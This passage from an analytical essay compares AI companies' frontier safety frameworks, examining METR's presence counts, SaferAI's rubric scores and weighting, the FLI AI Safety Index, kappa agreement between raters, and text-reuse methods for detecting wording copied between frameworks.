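The three lists resemble each other, but this doesn't confirm that they capture the true structure of a safety framework, because their sources overlap. The Frontier Model Forum used its members' frameworks and referred readers to METR for examples, and the Institute's researchers summarised the thinking of many of the same companies. The Forum later described a growing consensus on the high-level structure of frameworks, but "significant variation in how they are implemented", when it introduced a series of technical reports. Its report of variation is the more telling evidence, since an industry body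 has reason to emphasise consensus.

### How little can count as present

METR defines a condition for halting development as a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations are ready. It counts NVIDIA among the eight companies that have one, and quotes a single sentence from page 14 of NVIDIA's framework as evidence. The sentence is about detecting risks early, "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

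NVIDIA doesn't explain there what would make a pause necessary, who would decide, or what would have to happen before work resumed. It is also one of the three companies for which METR found no capability thresholds, which might have supplied the trigger. Taken strictly, the sentence describes something NVIDIA has but doesn't commit the company to using it. OpenAI gets the same mark for an instruction to halt further development at its Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. METR left NVIDIA out of this row in March 2025, so including it later was presumably a close call, unless NVIDIA changed its text in between.

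The row for updates, where all twelve companies have a mark, is even more mixed. METR's definition calls for a procedure, but Naver says only that its framework will be "continuously updated to keep up with changing environments", and xAI says only that it intends to publish updates. If an analyst accepted only passages that state how often the company will review its policy or name someone who must review or approve changes, then of the passages METR quotes, the seven from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon would qualify. If the analyst required both, four would be left. Anthropic's would be excluded because it names an approver but no interval.

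The last result shows that strict rules can mislead too. Anthropic has the best-documented record of revisions of any company, yet a reasonable-sounding rule would mark its update policy absent. Four is not the one right count, because twelve, seven and four are answers to different questions, and the analyst has to say which question they asked.

Accountability is the broadest heading. METR defines it as the intention to have both internal and external oversight. The passages it quotes from Naver and NVIDIA mention only people inside the company, and the one from Google DeepMind covers only sharing information with governments and other outsiders. The full documents may contain more, and Google DeepMind's does mention corporate governance bodies in its section on updates. Still, a reader can't tell from the mark which kind of oversight a company has. A narrower row, such as whether staff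 have a protected way to report violations, would be more informative. METR quotes provisions that let staff raise concerns at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, though xAI's covers only imminent threats to public safety.

Some marks depend on which element an analyst files a passage under. Magic writes that if its dangerous-capability tests trigger, mitigations "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use". METR lists this under deployment mitigations and marks Magic as having no condition for halting deployment. Naver writes that it should deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective, and METR lists that passage under both mitigations and halting deployment. The two statements are about equally strong. In a footnote to its 2024 edition, METR described Magic's policy as including a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without testing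 them and enacting mitigations. Adding Magic would bring the count for halting deployment to ten.

It is reasonable to count a passage twice when it contains two commitments. Google DeepMind's conditions for treating a model's risk as acceptable cover "further development or deployment", and METR prints the whole passage under both headings. Because of this repetition, the nine rows contain fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence.

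A framework can be recorded as having an element when its version measures something else. METR lists xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. The limits it quotes from xAI are that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits measure how a model behaves with its safeguards working, while a capability threshold is supposed to describe what the model could do if they failed. A model could therefore meet both limits and still know how to make a weapon.

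### What the counts are good for

Presence counts are still worth making. They take little effort, anyone can check them, and they quickly show which companies' frameworks to read more closely. Because a framework needs so little text to get a mark, a missing mark is often more informative than a present one.

Capability elicitation is a good example. If testers make little effort to bring out what a model can do, its score can stay below the threshold, and none of the promised safeguards takes effect. METR found nothing on elicitation in five frameworks. Four belong to companies that few people would place at the frontier, and the fifth is xAI's. Among the large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), only xAI has any gaps. Its framework also lacks conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations, so it is a reasonable place to start for a reader with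 little time.

If a framework seems to lack an element, that absence needs checking before anyone relies on it. The analyst may have filed the passage under another heading, as with Magic, or the company may cover the subject in a separate document. Cohere's framework addresses the risks that business customers face, so it may lack thresholds because the company chose to write a different sort of document. Treating that difference in scope as a disagreement about how to handle catastrophic risk would be misleading.

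Counts are much weaker as evidence of agreement. A shared mark only means that two companies address the same subject, and their approaches can conflict. Naver and Magic both have a mark for evaluation frequency, but Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, while Magic promises a full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models pass 50% on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they evaluate, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether they would delete a model's weights or just pause development. Two companies can differ in all these ways and still have identical rows in METR's table. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have all nine elements, but Stelling and colleagues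 scored them 34% and 20%.

Summaries tend to overstate how much the frameworks agree. In its conclusion, METR writes that "nearly every policy" describes capability thresholds, though by its own count a quarter of them don't. An Oxford analysis cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the frameworks more cautiously, as increasingly sharing a high-level structure but often differing in terminology and specificity.

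A third category between present and absent would fix much of the problem. An analyst could write "mentioned" where a company refers to a subject without saying what the company will do or when. NVIDIA's sentence about pausing would go there, and so would the five update policies that give neither an interval nor an approver. It would also help to have two people code the texts separately and to publish the passages on which they disagreed, including those they finally rejected. METR shows what it counted, but readers have to work out why it didn't count a passage like Magic's.

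## Rating how strong each commitment is

Under a presence count, a firm promise and a passing remark score the same. To tell them apart, an analyst can grade each passage against a written standard, or rubric. A rubric needs a list of criteria, a scale that describes what earns each score, and weights for combining the scores into a total. In a study last updated in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues used a rubric of 65 criteria to grade the twelve published frameworks, and they explained the reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

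### From a sentence to a score

The criteria come from a risk management framework that three of the study's authors had helped to write earlier. They fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

- Risk identification is about which dangers a company looks for, and how it would notice new ones.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it turns that into thresholds.
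- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and how the company monitors them.
- Risk governance is about who decides and who checks the decision.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. It describes what outsiders might expect of a dangerous industry, so low scores were likely.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
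| 25% | Limited, sparse information |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including edge cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scale's steps are smaller at the bottom because the difference between silence and a bare mention matters more than fine distinctions in the middle. Discretionary wording lowers a score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

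For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon's security measures 90% for precision. Amazon describes the measures over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. They scored 50% on whether Amazon shows that they are sufficient. Amazon proves mathematically that some of its critical security software behaves as intended, but doesn't explain why the measures together would stop the attackers it has in mind. The measures scored 0% on outside verification.

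Amazon's precision score of 90% counts for 60% of its security score and its sufficiency score for the other 40%, which gives 74%. A higher score for outside verification would have replaced that figure, because under the rubric a company can reach the same goal by either route. The weighted average of security (74%, weight 35%), safeguards against misuse (25%, weight 35%) and assurance that a model won't cause harm by its own actions (10%, weight 30%) is 38%. This average counts for half of the risk treatment score. Monitoring, at 8%, counts for the other half, so Amazon gets 23% for risk treatment, which makes up a quarter of its total. The precision score therefore adds 2.4 points to an overall score of 18%.

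Two frameworks can also earn the same score for different reasons, because the scale combines how detailed a provision is with how binding it is. G42 and OpenAI both score 50% for how precisely they define deployment safeguards. G42 defines its measures in detail for three of its four capability levels and leaves out the highest. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to them. Separate scores for how detailed and how binding provisions are would better show whether frameworks require the same action.

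### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
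| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. The medians of the four dimensions are between 16% and 21%, but even frameworks with the same overall score can differ within a dimension. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, yet xAI scores 22% on risk identification and 5% on risk treatment, while NVIDIA scores 14% on both.

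Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two companies, have total scores only a point apart, but their scores on individual criteria differ widely. Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive in charge of risk and 10% for having a committee that advises management on it, while OpenAI scores 0% and 90%. For how often they test their models, Anthropic scores 100% and OpenAI 0%. Because two frameworks can have similar totals and very different scores on individual criteria, checking whether they agree requires comparing them criterion by criterion.

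Stelling and colleagues calculate the peer ceiling by taking the highest score any company earned on each criterion and adding these up with the usual weights. The result, 51%, is nearly three times the median score. They argue that companies could do much better by copying each other. Even the low-ranked frameworks contain provisions worth copying. Cohere came last overall but has the highest score for deciding which risks to work on first, because it assesses both how likely and how severe each one is. Naver, second from last, ties with OpenAI on board oversight.

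The ceiling may be optimistic, though. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study counts as frontier developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Rating errors also tend to raise the ceiling, because a score that is too high may well become the best score for its criterion, while one that is too low usually has no effect. Nobody has tested whether provisions from twelve different companies would work together in one framework.

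### How much depends on the weights

The weights reflect the raters' own view of what matters. When the weights are multiplied through, explaining why a framework leaves out a risk counts for 5% of the total score, about six times as much as a culture in which staff can report violations (about 0.8%). A former employee of an AI company might well give the reporting culture more weight.

The dimension scores are public, so a reader can recalculate the totals with other weights. The table shows recalculated totals for the top seven companies, first without governance and then with governance counted double.

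| Company | Equal weights | Without governance | Governance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | 27% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| Amazon | 18% | 17% | 19% |

Without the governance score, OpenAI moves into first place, G42 drops from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie. With governance given double weight, Google DeepMind falls behind both Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is especially sensitive to the weights. Google DeepMind would be ahead if risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the other dimensions sharing the rest equally.

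Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two under all three sets of weights, and Magic, Naver and Cohere are the bottom three. Those groupings are worth relying on, but the order in between depends mostly on the weights.

### How far to trust a single score

One researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. No two people scored the same material independently, so it is unknown how often independent scorers would agree.

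The division of labour also affects comparisons between dimensions. The peer ceiling is 47 points lower for risk analysis than for governance, probably partly because the field is young. But different people gave the first scores in these two dimensions, and the reviewers checked consistency between companies, not between dimensions. Some of the gap may therefore come from one rater being more generous than the other, though this is unlikely to explain all of it.

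A few inconsistencies in the study show how much a single score can vary. G42's governance score is 38% in the main results but 42% in the discussion and the appendix. Most of the difference comes from G42's promise of independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy, which the study scores at 10% in one passage, 25% in another and 50% in the appendix. G42's score for handling incidents is 50% in the text but 75% in the appendix. Replacing the appendix scores with 25% for audit and 50% for incidents lowers the 42% to 38%, so the higher figure is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring.

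No company's overall score differs by more than one point between the two versions, and the ranking stays the same. Errors on individual criteria largely cancel out across the 65 criteria. But the score on a single criterion can apparently shift by a step or two when the same team reconsiders the same sentence.

Discretionary wording is also hard to rate. Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. Stelling and colleagues interpret this phrase in two defensible ways. They cite it as an example of the company's reliance on discretion, but they also use it to justify giving the company 75%, the highest score for monitoring whether safeguards still work, because it was the most explicit reference to such monitoring in any framework.

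SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which raises a further doubt. The raters might have been lenient towards a text their organisation had worked on. The framework might also score well because people who shared SaferAI's idea of good risk management helped write it. Its score would then measure how closely it follows that idea, and a sound framework built on different principles would score lower. The effect on the industry-wide findings seems limited. Leaving G42 out would lower the governance ceiling from 75% to about 69%, mainly because G42 is the only company with a full management committee for risk.

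Even a perfectly consistent rater would score only what a framework describes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

### Other instruments, and why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Company safety policies were being rated before most of the frameworks existed. In October 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices on the same day that six leading companies released their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues rapidly reviewed the policies against that list in *AI Safety Policies* and found that companies were falling short of it.

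Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a more general rubric that grades safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but they didn't apply it. One criterion is robustness, and Stelling and colleagues object that a word like this names a good property without telling a company which practices would achieve it. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but nobody has checked. An expert can keep seven criteria in mind while reading, and it is easier to argue about whether a framework is robust than about whether one criterion deserves 2.6% of the total. But two experts may mean different things by "robust" without realizing it.

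AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2025), who also co-wrote the 2023 review. He first collected actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, then evaluated the companies on them (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*). When he announced the current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman thought the numbers were still much better than nothing, and one of the site's designers said they helped people find the interesting parts. The reader's question also applies to SaferAI's percentages. A score of 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic has removed a third of the risk, and there is no reason to think that going from 10% to 20% is as hard, or as useful, as going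 from 40% to 50%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of seven experts to grade AI companies. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, but only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts then graded each domain from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts agreed.

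| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Future of Life Institute gives Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. It explains that these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. A rubric that scored only company texts would have had nothing to grade for either company. The institute gives the same explanation for DeepSeek's grade, but that grade is an F. xAI did publish a framework, and its grade is only one step above a D-.

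Changes in rank can also exaggerate how much a company's grade changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth place since the previous edition. Its grade rose only from D to D+. Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all had a D in the previous edition, so small differences decided their order.

The ratings differ most visibly for Meta and Google DeepMind, which score almost the same in SaferAI's study and far apart on AI Lab Watch. The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's index show where the gap comes from. Google DeepMind is only one step above Meta on safety frameworks (C to C-), but three steps above it on risk assessment (C+ to D+) and four on information sharing (B- to D+). AI Lab Watch shows a similar pattern in two categories where the framework's wording has little effect on the score.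 It gives Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0% for sharing information about risks, and 26% and 0% for planning ahead.

So the raters roughly agree that the two frameworks are about equally strong, and they rank the companies differently because some of them also judge what the companies do. The Institute's grades for safety frameworks alone and SaferAI's totals put the five companies that both rated in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind switching places. This agreement is more reassuring than it may look, because SaferAI rated texts from 2025 and the Institute's panel could consider later versions. But five companies is a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI come out on top in almost any comparison.

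### Measuring whether raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is very common. Two raters who each answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases without reading anything. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

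Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater answers "yes". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

METR and SaferAI both assessed whether companies commit to halting, so their results can illustrate how to calculate agreement between raters. METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Magic and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave their top score for halting, 50%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If METR's eight and SaferAI's four each count as a "yes", both have a "yes" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a "no" for Amazon, Cohere and Naver. They agree on 6 of the 12 companies, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 1/2.

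METR's answer is "yes" for 2/3 of the companies and SaferAI's for 1/3. Two raters answering at random at those rates would both say "yes" in 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of cases and both say "no" in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 4/9. Kappa is (1/2 − 4/9) ÷ (1 − 4/9) = 0.10, so the agreement is hardly better than guessing.

A SaferAI score of 50% requires a structured approach, which is much more than METR's mark requires, so their disagreement doesn't show that somebody read the frameworks carelessly. If 25% is enough for a "yes", nine companies in SaferAI's appendix qualify, and only Google DeepMind, Naver and Cohere fall short. Agreement then rises to 9 of 12 and kappa to 0.40.

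The two instruments also differ in scope, since METR's row covers only halting development, while SaferAI's criterion accepts a commitment to pause "development and/or deployment". Amazon promises not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards but makes no promise about development, so it has no mark in METR's row and scores 25% from SaferAI. METR's two rows on halting, taken together, are the closest match to SaferAI's criterion, and they cover every company except Cohere. A brief passage is enough to meet METR's standard, so the closest match to it is any SaferAI score above zero, and Cohere is again the only company that fails.

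| What counts as "yes" for METR | What counts as "yes" for SaferAI | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | 50% or more | 6 of 12 | 44% | 0.10 |
| Halting development | 25% or more | 9 of 12 | 58% | 0.40 |
| Halting either | 25% or more | 10 of 12 | 71% | 0.43 |
| Halting either | Above 0% | 12 of 12 | 85% | 1.00 |

METR and SaferAI disagree only because METR measures whether a company has addressed a subject at all, while SaferAI measures how well it has done so. An analyst should still settle on the definitions before looking at the results, since trying enough cut-offs can eventually produce the desired kappa.

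With only twelve companies, kappa is also very unstable. SaferAI's appendix gives OpenAI 25% for halting, not the 50% in the text, and using the appendix figure in the first row lowers kappa from 0.10 to 0. The kappa of 1 in the last row depends entirely on Cohere. If METR had found one vague sentence about pausing in Cohere's framework, it would have marked every company "yes". The two raters would still agree on 11 of 12 companies, but kappa would fall to 0 because METR's answers would no longer distinguish between companies. A study that reports kappa for so few companies should print the individual marks beside it.

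None of this measures how consistently people apply one rubric. That would take at least two raters who score the same frameworks separately and keep their scores from before any discussion. For a scale like SaferAI's, the usual measure is weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as less serious than one between 0% and 90%. Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, such a test would take fairly little work. A second team could score the frameworks on a sample of the criteria without seeing the existing scores, then compare the two sets. The criteria with the most disagreement would probably need rewriting before anyone used them to track change over time.

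## Measuring copied and shared wording

A program that counts shared words gives the same answer every time, whereas two people can score the same clause differently. Political scientists use such programs to find text reuse in laws and treaties, meaning wording that appears in two documents because one copied the other or both copied a third. The same methods could show whether AI companies took wording from each other's safety frameworks and, in favourable cases, which company used it first. They are much less useful for judging whether the companies promised the same thing.

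### Ways to compare two texts

The simplest method cuts each text into overlapping runs of words and counts the runs that both contain. Microsoft's phrase "we will pause development and deployment" has four runs of three words, from "we will pause" to "development and deployment". If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two texts, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity measures shared wording by comparing the runs of consecutive words in two texts. It is the number of distinct runs found in both texts divided by the number found in at least one of them. It is 0 when the texts share no runs and 1 when they contain the same runs. Runs of ten words are good for catching copying, since two people rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance. Runs of one word pick up looser resemblances because they compare only the texts' vocabularies.

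The index can be low even when a short text is copied from a much longer one. If a framework has 1,000 runs, all copied from a rival's framework that has 10,000, the index is only 0.1. Dividing the shared runs by the number in the shorter text gives 1, so both figures are worth reporting when frameworks differ a lot in length.

Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs. The analyst turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the combined vocabulary, and calculates

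$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the counts of word $i$ in the two texts. A score of 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The order of the words makes no difference, so "we will pause the model, not deploy it" and "we will deploy the model, not pause it" score 1.

Analysts often weight the counts so that rare words matter more. A common weight is $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Among twelve frameworks, a word found in two gets a weight of about 1.8, and a word found in all twelve gets 0. This helps find unusual phrases that two companies share, but it also removes the vocabulary that has spread to every company. A study of ceremonial convergence needs to measure that vocabulary, so it should report the unweighted score too.

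Smith-Waterman alignment, which biologists developed to match genetic sequences, looks for the best matching stretch within two texts and tolerates small edits. The program fills in a grid with one text along each side. The cell $H(i,j)$ holds the score of the best match that ends at character $i$ of one text and character $j$ of the other:

$$H(i,j) = \max\{\,0,\; H(i-1,j-1) + W(x_i,y_j),\; E(i,j),\; F(i,j)\,\}$$

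$W$ is positive if the two characters are the same and negative if they differ. $E$ and $F$ are the best scores for matches that end in a gap, where one text has words that the other lacks. Because a score can't fall below 0, an unrelated passage doesn't lower the score of a good match after it. The program starts from the highest-scoring cell and works back to a zero to recover the matching stretch. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) added 2 points for each matching character and subtracted 1 for each mismatch. For each gap, they subtracted 5 points plus half a point for each skipped character.

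All three methods miss paraphrase, which sentence embeddings can catch. A neural network trained on a lot of text turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst compares these lists by cosine similarity. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. In *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give their AI products, the prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for similar meaning but shared essentially no text.

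Language models can also rate how similar two documents are. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used five models to do this for a set of AI safety documents. The models' ratings varied widely on at least one subject, the authentication of AI-generated content. The choice of model is therefore another source of disagreement between raters.

### What copied wording revealed about laws and treaties

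Wilkerson and colleagues wanted to know where the contents of the 2010 American health care law came from. The 906-page law had little legislative history because the Senate had inserted it into a six-page bill about mortgages for service members. The researchers collected every version of every bill from that Congress, almost 29,000 texts, and split them into 119,704 sections. This made 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections, so they aligned only the 1.6 million or so pairs that shared at least five runs of ten words.

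Three people then labelled 3,400 of the matches by hand, noting whether the two sections proposed the same policy. The team used these labels to choose a cut-off score of 1,046. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, though every Republican in Congress opposed the law. The official list of related bills was much shorter and included two mortgage bills unrelated to health care.

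Trade agreements often take three to five years to negotiate, but much of their text can still be copied. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared several hundred agreements in pairs and found that most took the overwhelming majority of their content word for word from existing ones. At least a hundred took 80% or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, according to the abstract of the published article, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Allee and Elsig also point to an agreement between Canada and Peru that contains a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time. So a company that spent months on its safety framework may still have copied most of it.

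The abstract links copying mostly to governments with little capacity, which lean on templates, and to powerful states that want to spread their preferred rules. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, found something similar in American states. They gathered nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and recorded each new law's highest cosine similarity (from 0 to 100) to any earlier state's law. They used only the highest score because laws on the same subject always share some words. Their model predicts that a law from California, whose legislature is the most professional, will score about 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire, whose legislature is the least professional. They suspected that a lack of money for staff was the main reason, but this result was no longer statistically significant under a method with weaker assumptions.

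If AI companies behave like legislatures, the smaller developers, with fewer people to write policy, probably copied more than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022), a news site about state and local government, that copying was associated with laws working about 12% less well, though simply having the policy got a state most of the way there. A company that copied a rival's safeguards without the staff or systems to run them could also find them less effective.

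### Shared wording as a sign of shared policy

After Wilkerson and colleagues filtered out boilerplate, their score identified 97% of the section pairs that shared a policy idea. But about a third of the pairs it flagged did not share one. Most of these false alarms were standard provisions the filter had missed.

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared about 500,000 state bills by aligning each with the 500 most similar bills from other states. To test the alignment scores, the study used 1,000 bills from lists in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Two bills with a score above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs from the same list scored lower, so a cutoff of 100 would have missed them. Alignment did only slightly better than plain cosine similarity, scoring 0.17 against 0.15, while guessing scored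 0.06.

Two frameworks with no wording in common may therefore still have the same policy. High scores also pass the test fairly easily, because two bills can be on the same list and require different things. Small edits cause the mistakes that matter most for safety frameworks. Wilkerson and colleagues left tariff bills out of their wider analysis because hundreds of them are nearly identical and may differ only in a couple of characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. In Jansa and colleagues' study, Indiana's safe haven law, which lets a parent give up an infant safely, scores 71.2 against the Texas law it copied from, but it sets a lower age limit for the infants it covers.

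### How to run the study on safety frameworks

Nobody appears to have published a study of text reuse across AI safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues divide earlier research on the frameworks into descriptions of their contents and assessments of their adequacy, and neither kind measures copied wording. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It traces how each company's commitments change from one version to the next, but not whether wording moves between companies. Zhu's published collection of 43 framework texts from the twelve companies would make a good starting point. It includes files that a company replaced without changing the version label.

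The first step is to remove page headers and tables of contents, which a program would count as repeated text. Company names need a neutral placeholder so that sentences differing only in the name count as identical. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, for example, three coding assistants introduce themselves with the same sentence except for the name. Numbers, dates and verbs such as "will" and "may" must stay in. Many text programs drop very common words by default, and some of their lists include "will", "must" and "may", which show how firm a promise is.

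The analyst then splits each framework into paragraphs and aligns every paragraph with every paragraph of the other eleven. If each framework had 200 paragraphs, that would make about 2.6 million comparisons. Wilkerson and colleagues ran 1.6 million in 28 minutes on 50 processors in old servers, so the analyst doesn't need to discard pairs that share no ten-word run. That filter could miss shared commitments, because a commitment can be shorter than ten words.

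The cut-off score also needs replacing. At 2 points a character, a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 80 to 90 words. The invented clauses of Firm A and Firm B cover the same topic and begin with the same 16 words but contain different promises, and they would score only a little over 200. A study of frameworks would have to set its own cut-off by labelling a sample of passages by hand.

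Boilerplate is harder to deal with. Linder and colleagues lower the score of any match that resembles many other matches:

$$S^*_{X,Y} = S_{X,Y}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos(m_{X,Y}, m_i)\right)$$

Here $S_{X,Y}$ is the alignment score for documents $X$ and $Y$, $m_{X,Y}$ is the matching text, and $m_1$ to $m_{1000}$ are other matches chosen at random. A match with an average similarity of 0.8 to the random ones keeps only a fifth of its score. In a collection of half a million bills on every subject, this mostly removes standard legal phrases. With twelve documents on one subject, it would wrongly treat a sentence about dangerous abilities that all twelve companies had copied as boilerplate. The random matches should come from unrelated corporate documents instead.

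An analyst can set a baseline by measuring how alike the same twelve companies' unrelated documents are, such as their privacy policies and codes of conduct. If the safety frameworks are no more alike than the codes of conduct, the frameworks' shared wording may only reflect how large companies write policies.

Twelve companies make 66 pairs, but each company is in eleven of them, so the pairs aren't independent and ordinary significance tests would overstate the evidence. Linder and colleagues had the same problem with pairs of states when they tested whether states known to imitate each other also shared more text. They shuffled the labels 5,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced a link as strong as the real one. The same method would work for testing whether members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, share more wording with each other than with outsiders.

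The last step is to account for phrases from known common sources. These include the commitments that companies signed in Seoul, METR's example drafts, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* and, for texts from 2025 onwards, the new statutes. The analyst aligns each framework with these documents, marks the matching passages, and then compares the frameworks with and without them. Reporting only the comparison without them would understate agreement, since a company that copies a sentence from the Seoul text has still committed itself to it.

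### Finding out who copied whom

Version dates help trace shared wording to its source. If a phrase appears in one company's 2023 framework and another's 2025 framework, the later company may have copied the earlier one, but the reverse is impossible. A study that used only the latest versions could get the direction wrong, because the company that published the phrase first might have dropped it and then taken it up again from a rival. Wilkerson and colleagues could be fairly confident about where the health care law's wording came from only because the bill had concerned something else until the Senate replaced its contents. They warn that, for most laws, the bill may have influenced other bills before it passed.

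A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a date. Nobody would put Colombia's schedule in a treaty with Peru without copying it from another text. Jansa and colleagues describe a similar mistake in Missouri, where the governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the error from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, an interest group. A safety framework might show copying in the same way if it refers to a section that exists only in a rival's document, or uses a term it never defines.

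Even with evidence from dates and mistakes, two companies may share a phrase because both took it from a third party. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015) found that on two issues, state legislators tended to base their laws on interest groups' model bills rather than on other states' laws. Comparing only the laws would have suggested that the states were learning from each other. But an analyst can only account for public sources. If a consultant or former employee brought the same private draft to two companies, the shared wording would look exactly like copying between them.

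*Configuration, Not Conscience* acknowledges that text alone can't show whether one developer influenced another or both followed a common convention. Shared wording is strong evidence of borrowing when it is a long, oddly worded sentence that no common source contains, but a phrase such as "severe harm" is too ordinary to show it.

### Similar words with different force

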